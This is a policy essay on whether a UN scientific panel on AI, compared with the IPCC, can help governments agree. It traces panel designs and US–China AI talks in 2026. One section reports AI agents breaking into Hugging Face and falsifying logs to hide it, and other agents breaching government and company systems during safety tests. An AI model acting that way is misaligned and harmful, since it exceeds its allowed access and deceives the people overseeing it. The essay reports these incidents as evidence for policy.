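Haas's earlier research on pollution in the Mediterranean is some of the best evidence for this. He found that the international clean-up plan gave a group of experts more influence inside their governments, and that they then steered those governments towards new objectives. The plan changed policy by strengthening people permanently involved in making it, which would be hard to do with a report alone.

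In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, an Oxford white paper, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) try to build this into the panel's structure. They propose four working groups, one of which would help governments and workers learn to use AI, and they expect the groups to create epistemic communities in their fields.

Expertise doesn't guarantee influence, though. Many poorer countries belong to the IPCC but rarely speak at its plenaries. According to Velasco and colleagues, perspectives from richer countries also dominated the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation in its early years. Haas describes leaders who use experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, to defend waiting, or to share the blame if things go wrong.

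AI meets the conditions for this route better than for the others, because many governments lack expertise and know it. But the governments that most need to learn are not the ones racing to build frontier AI. Teaching these less expert governments could widen support for a treaty and help them bargain for better terms, while leaving the rivalry between the United States and China largely unchanged.

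### A problem that negotiators can bargain over

Before governments can bargain over a problem, they need to agree on what it is. Scientists help define it, and their definition affects which solutions negotiators consider. Under the Kyoto Protocol, for example, governments used IPCC figures to convert greenhouse gases into a common unit. One tonne of methane counted as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a country could meet a 100-tonne target by cutting 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide or just under five tonnes of methane. Without such a unit, governments would have had to bargain over each gas separately.

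Governments also influence scientists. Allan, in *Producing the Climate* (2016), explains why governments treat the climate mainly as a geophysical system and less as a living one. In the 1950s, state agencies, especially parts of the US military, steered and sped up geophysical research, which later shaped the terms of climate politics. If Allan is right, governments' priorities had already influenced what scientists could tell them by the time scientists defined the problem.

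The same thing may be happening with AI. Companies decide much of what researchers can measure, and governments told the UN panel to leave out military systems. A panel that defines the problem as unsafe commercial products will lead negotiators towards product tests, while one that defines it as a race for power might lead them to consider limits on compute.

AI also lacks a common unit comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide. Training compute is the obvious candidate, but Bommasani finds researchers divided over using it as a threshold. Some support it if governments apply it well, some think it is too poor a guide to risk, and others would use it only alongside more direct measures.

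Open-weight models are a more hopeful example. Experts broadly agree that governments should judge these models by their "marginal" risk, meaning the harm they add to what people could already do with other tools, but disagree about how large that risk is. An agreed measure is roughly what negotiators need from a panel, because they can bargain over a quantity before they agree on its size. But a shared measure doesn't make them want a deal. The common unit for greenhouse gases made climate negotiations more manageable without settling who should make the cuts.

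### Which panel design reaches which obstacle

A panel's ability to create common knowledge depends on governments publicly accepting its findings, while its ability to reduce uncertainty about the state of the world depends more on scientists being free to report what they find. The proposed designs therefore differ mainly in who controls the text of the panel's reports.

| Design | Who controls the text | Obstacle it reaches best | Main weakness |
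|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC model | Scientists draft, and governments approve the summary by consensus | Doubt about what other governments accept | Slow, and open to political dilution |
| UN panel | Independent experts | Uncertainty about the state of the world | Governments can ignore it |
| Pouget and colleagues' two reports | Governments help write one, scientists control the other | Both, but in separate reports | Governments can cite whichever suits them |
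| Morse and colleagues' council | Experts draft, and 40 member states can amend by a two-thirds vote | Uncertainty about the state of the world, with some evidence of who objects | A large minority could block a report |

No panel built to any of these designs would inspect data centres, punish states that cheat or compensate countries that lose from an agreement. A panel could affect enforcement and distribution problems only indirectly, by changing how governments see their interests.

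Pouget and colleagues think one body can't be fast, independent, inclusive and politically influential at once. They want governments involved in the slower UN report partly because officials who write a report together build relationships that may help in later negotiations. They consider the OECD the most competent of three candidates to host the yearly report, but its members are mostly rich and Western-aligned. Of the other two candidates, a network of national AI safety institutes would include even fewer countries, and the International Science Council has weaker funding.

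The two existing AI assessments have only half of this arrangement. Experts control the text of both, and neither involves governments in writing and accepting the findings.

Morse and colleagues try to combine the two functions in one body. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would draft the yearly report, and a council of 40 member states would review it. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take two-thirds of the council, or 27 votes if every member voted. A single government therefore couldn't get a sentence deleted by holding out, as it can try to do under the IPCC's consensus rule. But approving the whole report would also take 27 votes, so 14 states could block it and demand changes in return for their support.

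The footnotes could be useful because they would make it public if the United States or China rejected a finding about loss of control. A government's silence would be weaker evidence that it accepted the finding, but still better than what the UN panel provides, since governments don't have to respond to its report.

Morse and colleagues would bar people with current ties to industry or government from the main committee. Each of four working groups, with 15 to 20 members, could include up to three experts with industry ties. At most 12 of the 60 to 80 members would then have such ties, a higher share than the four in forty on the UN panel, but these experts would not write the main report. The compromise is reasonable because people inside companies often know things that outsiders don't.

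### Independence and commitment

As with the IPCC, involving governments gives a report more political weight, but it also lets them weaken the report and slows it down. Pouget and colleagues put a typical IPCC cycle at five to seven years, which would be far too slow for frontier AI. Independent scientists can publish sooner and include findings that embarrass governments, but a government can welcome their report and do nothing.

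The UN's committee on atomic radiation is an intermediate model. The General Assembly created it in 1955, and 31 member states now appoint its experts. Governments supply data and review drafts but don't approve the final text. Velasco and colleagues credit the committee with shaping radiation safety standards around the world, partly because it leaves regulation to other bodies.

The UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, produced trusted science during the Cold War, which suggests that a panel can do so while great powers compete. But the United States and the Soviet Union kept building nuclear weapons even though they shared a source of information about radiation. An AI panel might similarly help governments agree on safety tests without persuading them to stop competing to develop AI faster. Pouget and colleagues also doubt that the model would work well for AI, because radiation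 science changes slowly and the committee avoids questions of economic benefit.

How much independence a panel should give up depends on what is blocking agreement. If governments don't know how dangerous AI is, requiring government approval of the report mostly adds delay. If they already know but doubt that their rivals accept it, a slower process that commits those rivals could be more useful, though it would commit them only to the facts. Oweke argues that the UN panel could earn political legitimacy without government approval, by being open about its procedures and representing a range of views. That might lead governments to trust the report, but it wouldn't show whether they intended to act on it.

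### The case that official consensus does harm

Some critics would prefer no official panel. Their immediate target was *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, a 2023 proposal by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. It called for a body that would establish "an independent, scientific consensus" about what AI can do and what is coming.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American think tank that opposes much government regulation, thinks an IPCC-style panel for AI would repeat the IPCC's faults. CEI's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* relays criticisms that the IPCC exaggerates risks, pressures scientists to conform and lets governments fill author teams with ideological allies. It also warns that an AI panel could end up approving new models before companies release them. In CEI's *Ex Google CEO's Call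 for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, James Broughel adds that official statements create "artificial consensuses" and marginalise sceptics.

A related objection in spiked's *AI hysteria is out of control* (2023) is that experts caused much of the alarm about AI. On this view, a panel would give official status to the people who caused the confusion. This objection has some merit, since people who already worry about AI may be more likely to study its dangers. But people who work for AI companies have an interest in playing the dangers down, so selection could bias a panel in either direction.

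The claim that consensus exaggerates danger is weaker. Pouget and colleagues report that critics have accused the IPCC of being too optimistic about climate impacts in order to reach political compromises. Bommasani cites research suggesting that a search for consensus favours expected, quantified outcomes and may exclude more extreme possibilities. Experts disagree most about AI's extreme risks, so a consensus report could easily include too little about them. The Irish adviser to the 2024 interim Safety Report, however, objected that its general tone was "excessively negative". The team published that dissent, which let readers judge it.

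CEI's concern about conformity is harder to answer, because consensus can silence people on either side. A panel can reduce the problem by reporting disagreements in a standard way, as the IPCC does. Morse and colleagues want an AI panel to include every credible position. Someone still has to decide which positions are credible, so their proposal would limit the pressure to conform but not remove it.

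The present UN panel can't even recommend a policy, so it gives little basis for the fear that a panel would license AI models. A future agreement could use the panel's findings to justify licensing, but governments would have to create that power separately.

An official consensus can also become a political target. Hess's account suggests that opponents of climate policy did much of the damage to climate science's authority, so abolishing the IPCC would probably not have prevented the conflict. An AI panel modelled closely on the IPCC might still face some of the same opponents, especially in the United States. Without a panel, governments would rely more on their own advisers and on AI companies, whose disagreements and conflicts of interest could be harder for outsiders to see.

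## How governments have acted on the AI assessments so far

The first full International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025 and the UN panel's preliminary report in July 2026, so governments have had some time to act on them. Supporters had made fairly clear predictions about how such assessments would help. At a February 2026 session recorded in Digital Watch's *Why science matters in global AI governance* (2026), Guterres said the UN panel would help member states move "from philosophical debates to technical coordination". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued that people often disagree about solutions because they understand the problem differently.

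France's AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, gave an example from employment: a government that expects AI to eliminate jobs may consider a universal basic income, while one that expects AI to change jobs will spend the money on retraining. Better forecasts would clearly help with that choice, but each government can make it alone. It is harder to tell whether shared assessments help governments make commitments to each other.

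### Paris and the vote on the UN panel

Governments first had a chance to act on the full Safety Report at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, within two weeks of its publication. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement calling for inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Neither gave the science as a reason, and Britain had commissioned the report. A year later, the United States reportedly declined to back the second edition after backing the first. It doesn't seem to have explained that decision publicly, so the decision is hard to interpret.

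The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI by consensus in August 2025, as Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). Six months later, the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote.

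The table gives the reasons or demands that governments stated in Paris and at the UN, and the obstacle that each suggests.

| Act | Government | Reason or demand | Obstacle it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to sign the Paris statement | United States | Too much regulation could kill the AI industry | Values, and possibly rivals |
| Refused to sign the Paris statement | Britain | The text lacked practical clarity on governance and did too little on national security | Rivals, or simply a weak text |
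| Voted against the UN panel's members | United States | The panel is an overreach of the UN's mandate, and the UN should not stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition | Objection to the UN, and rivals |
| Abstained on the members | Ukraine | The Russian expert has close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank | Distrust of a rival |
| Regretted that there was a vote | Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries | Developing countries need fair inclusion in AI governance | Distribution |
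| Asked the panel to change its priorities | China | Building countries' capacity to use AI should be a core issue | Distribution |
| Welcomed the panel | European Union | The panel's legitimacy depends on scientific excellence and independence | Facts |
| Urged the panel to publish its procedures | Britain | Governments must be able to trust how it uses evidence and handles disagreement | Facts |

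The governments that raised factual concerns supported the panel and wanted its findings to be credible. None of the governments that refused to sign or vote in favour argued that the evidence was too weak. The American objection also can't have been a reaction to the panel's findings, because the panel first met in March 2026.

The reasons governments give can be strategic, though. A government that wants to keep its lead in AI can object to the UN's mandate without admitting that it would accept more risk than its neighbours. Some of the American objection may also have had little to do with AI. In the Assembly's previous session, the United States cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, which 114 countries supported.

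Support can be strategic too. China risked little by backing a panel that can't inspect anyone or study military AI, and its call for capacity-building probably pleased many developing countries. Governments may also doubt the science more often than the table suggests, because one that thinks AI risks are exaggerated might rather argue about sovereignty than challenge forty scientists on the evidence.

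### The Geneva dialogue

The panel was due to present its report to governments at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Guterres had urged leaders to use the shared evidence to act together without delay. But the Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot bind its members, and its next session is not until May 2027 in New York. Two days of talks could not reasonably have been expected to produce a treaty, so the lack of one is weak evidence against the panel.

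The main governments had stated their positions before Geneva and have not visibly changed them since. The United States had objected to both the Dialogue and the panel in February. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November Trump was still promising to oppose "any form of globalist regulation". In September, China still wanted the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Group of 77 had asked for a fair say for developing countries, and the European Union had asked for independent science.

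*First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a commentary from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, readily accepts the panel's findings and moves on to how resources should be shared. It praises the panel for replacing "a competition of opinions" with a consensus based on evidence. It proposes that the panel next study subjects including public computing power, chip export controls, the funding of the Global Fund on AI, and how taxes and social security should change if AI weakens workers' bargaining power. It also points out that the panel's listed donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and one foundation, so rich countries are paying for a body that is supposed to serve everyone. The centre doesn't speak for the Chinese government, but its priorities are close to the ones China set out in New York.

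### Incidents as a rival source of facts

Within a week of the Geneva meeting, governments also had evidence from actual incidents. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes both cases. Google, Anthropic and Meta also reported that their agents had hacked other companies' systems during safety tests, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026).

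An incident can change a government's mind more than a cautious report can. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the safeguards on AI agents are weak. If they are weak, there is a 60 percent chance that a serious break-in will come to light within a year. If they are sound, the chance is 5 percent. If a break-in comes to light that year, the government should raise its estimate that the safeguards are weak from 30 to 84 percent.

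Now suppose a panel reports that no method guarantees that agents will follow instructions. It would very probably report this if safeguards were weak (say a 95 percent chance), but it would also probably do so if they usually worked (say 80 percent), because safeguards that usually work can still fail. The same government should then raise its estimate that safeguards are weak only to 34 percent. A panel could be more informative by estimating how often agents break their instructions, but it would need data from the developers.

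Incidents also provide evidence of harm across borders, which Dimitrov found missing for forests. If an American company's agent can get into an Australian government portal, Australia has a clear reason to care how American companies test their agents. And once an incident is widely reported, each government knows that the others have heard about it.

But governments can learn little from a break-in about how often such things happen or what more capable systems will do, and nothing about slower harms such as job losses. They may never hear about the break-in if the company keeps quiet. Governments can also draw opposite lessons from the same kind of event. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent treated AI-enabled hacking as a reason to race when he said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks,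 according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Governments therefore still need experts to work out what an incident means, and a panel could do some of that work.

### The US–China channel

In September 2026, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agreed to talk about AI incidents. Their trade officials met in New York on 20 September, three days before Xi Jinping arrived for a state visit. According to LB.ua, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security.

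At the end of Xi's visit, the two governments announced that they were setting up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while China kept "AI". The White House promised another exchange by November, and China promised one in November.

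Neither government mentioned the UN panel, the Safety Report, a company's warning or a particular incident when it announced the dialogue and channel. Bessent said he wanted more transparency between the two countries, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). Yeni Şafak reports that he also said future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. The UN panel had warned about similar dangers in July, but Bessent could just as easily have got these concerns from his own intelligence agencies or the news.

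Commentators made the connection to the summer's incidents more directly. LB.ua mentioned the companies' disclosures and their executives' calls for a slowdown in its story about the proposal. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that an agent getting unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely trigger for an alert. The break-ins may have led officials to choose an incident channel as the first step. But it would also be an obvious first step for officials who didn't know about the break-ins, because it requires few resources and doesn't slow anyone's AI development.

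Trade may have mattered as much as safety. The US and China held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead both the trade talks and the dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the AI agreement was one item in an eight-point package that included $30 billion of tariff reductions. Koremenos and colleagues' conjecture S2 predicts this bundling when states disagree over gains, but both leaders may also simply have wanted something to announce.

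The channel deals mainly with uncertainty about behaviour. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gave VOA the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American AI agent did this in China, Beijing would need to know quickly whether it was an accident or an attack, which a phone call might establish but a survey of published research could not.

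A warning alone may not be enough, because a state that had attacked on purpose would also call the attack an accident. Sharing logs or shutting down the model would make the sender's explanation more convincing, but could expose technical secrets. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. He also said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which are serious enough to pass on. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

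### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen, China, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing practices would be closer to a scientific panel's work than a hotline is, because governments that test models in similar ways can compare their results.

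Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent's department was therefore leading the talks on shared AI risks while writing new limits on China's AI industry. He may see no contradiction, since a government can want both to avoid accidents with a rival and to stay ahead of it.

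Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. In the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain "under human control". According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

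This promise was easy to make because it limits neither side's models or chips and leaves "major" undefined. It also had a precedent from November 2024, two months before the first full Safety Report, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries evidently don't need a scientific panel to make commitments of this kind.

In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But on 20 November, he told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He didn't say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

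Neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel published a new full report between those two statements. Meanwhile, growing technology outages in the United States had led Trump to replace his cyber director, and voters from both parties in the midterm elections had opposed the unlimited growth of data centres. These pressures seem more likely than a July report to have changed his tone. It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November or the summit counted as the promised exchange.

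### How much weight the sequence can bear

The UN panel's report had been out for less than five months when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In the climate and ozone talks, governments took about two years to respond to major findings, so it is much too early to call the panel a failure.

There is also no way to know how the United States and China would have behaved in 2026 without the two assessments. The closest available comparison is between the two governments. China welcomed the UN panel and the United States objected to it, yet both joined the same dialogue and kept competing. Their attitudes to the panel therefore didn't predict much about how they treated each other, although two countries are far too few for a general conclusion.

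Too much also happened at once to isolate what led to the September agreement. Between July and November, governments received the panel's report, saw a series of AI break-ins, heard company executives ask for a slowdown and negotiated over tariffs. Any of these could have contributed, and they probably influenced one another. For example, the break-ins may have made officials take the panel's warnings about agents more seriously, in which case it would be wrong to credit either alone.

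The United States never publicly accepted the UN panel's report or, apparently, the second Safety Report, so these events are not a clean test of whether governments reach agreement once they share the facts. They are better evidence about whether governments will accept an assessment in the first place. Better science is unlikely to solve the UN panel's problem with acceptance, because Washington objects to the UN's role.

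When Trump remarked on superintelligence, he publicly acknowledged a danger and agreed to discuss it with his main rival, in the same week that his government tightened its chip controls. That is roughly what one would expect if distrust were what held back agreement, though a passing comment is not a shared estimate of the risk. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, argues that the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows. VOA reports his view that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

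The next few months should help distinguish between some of the explanations. The trade truce between the two countries expires in January 2027. If trade talks then collapse but the AI talks continue, the AI talks were probably more than a bargaining chip. If the two governments negotiate guardrails, the terms will show whether they are willing to accept burdensome measures such as inspections or limits on compute. And if their negotiators use the panel's definitions or its advice on testing, the panel will have had some influence, even if neither government credits it.
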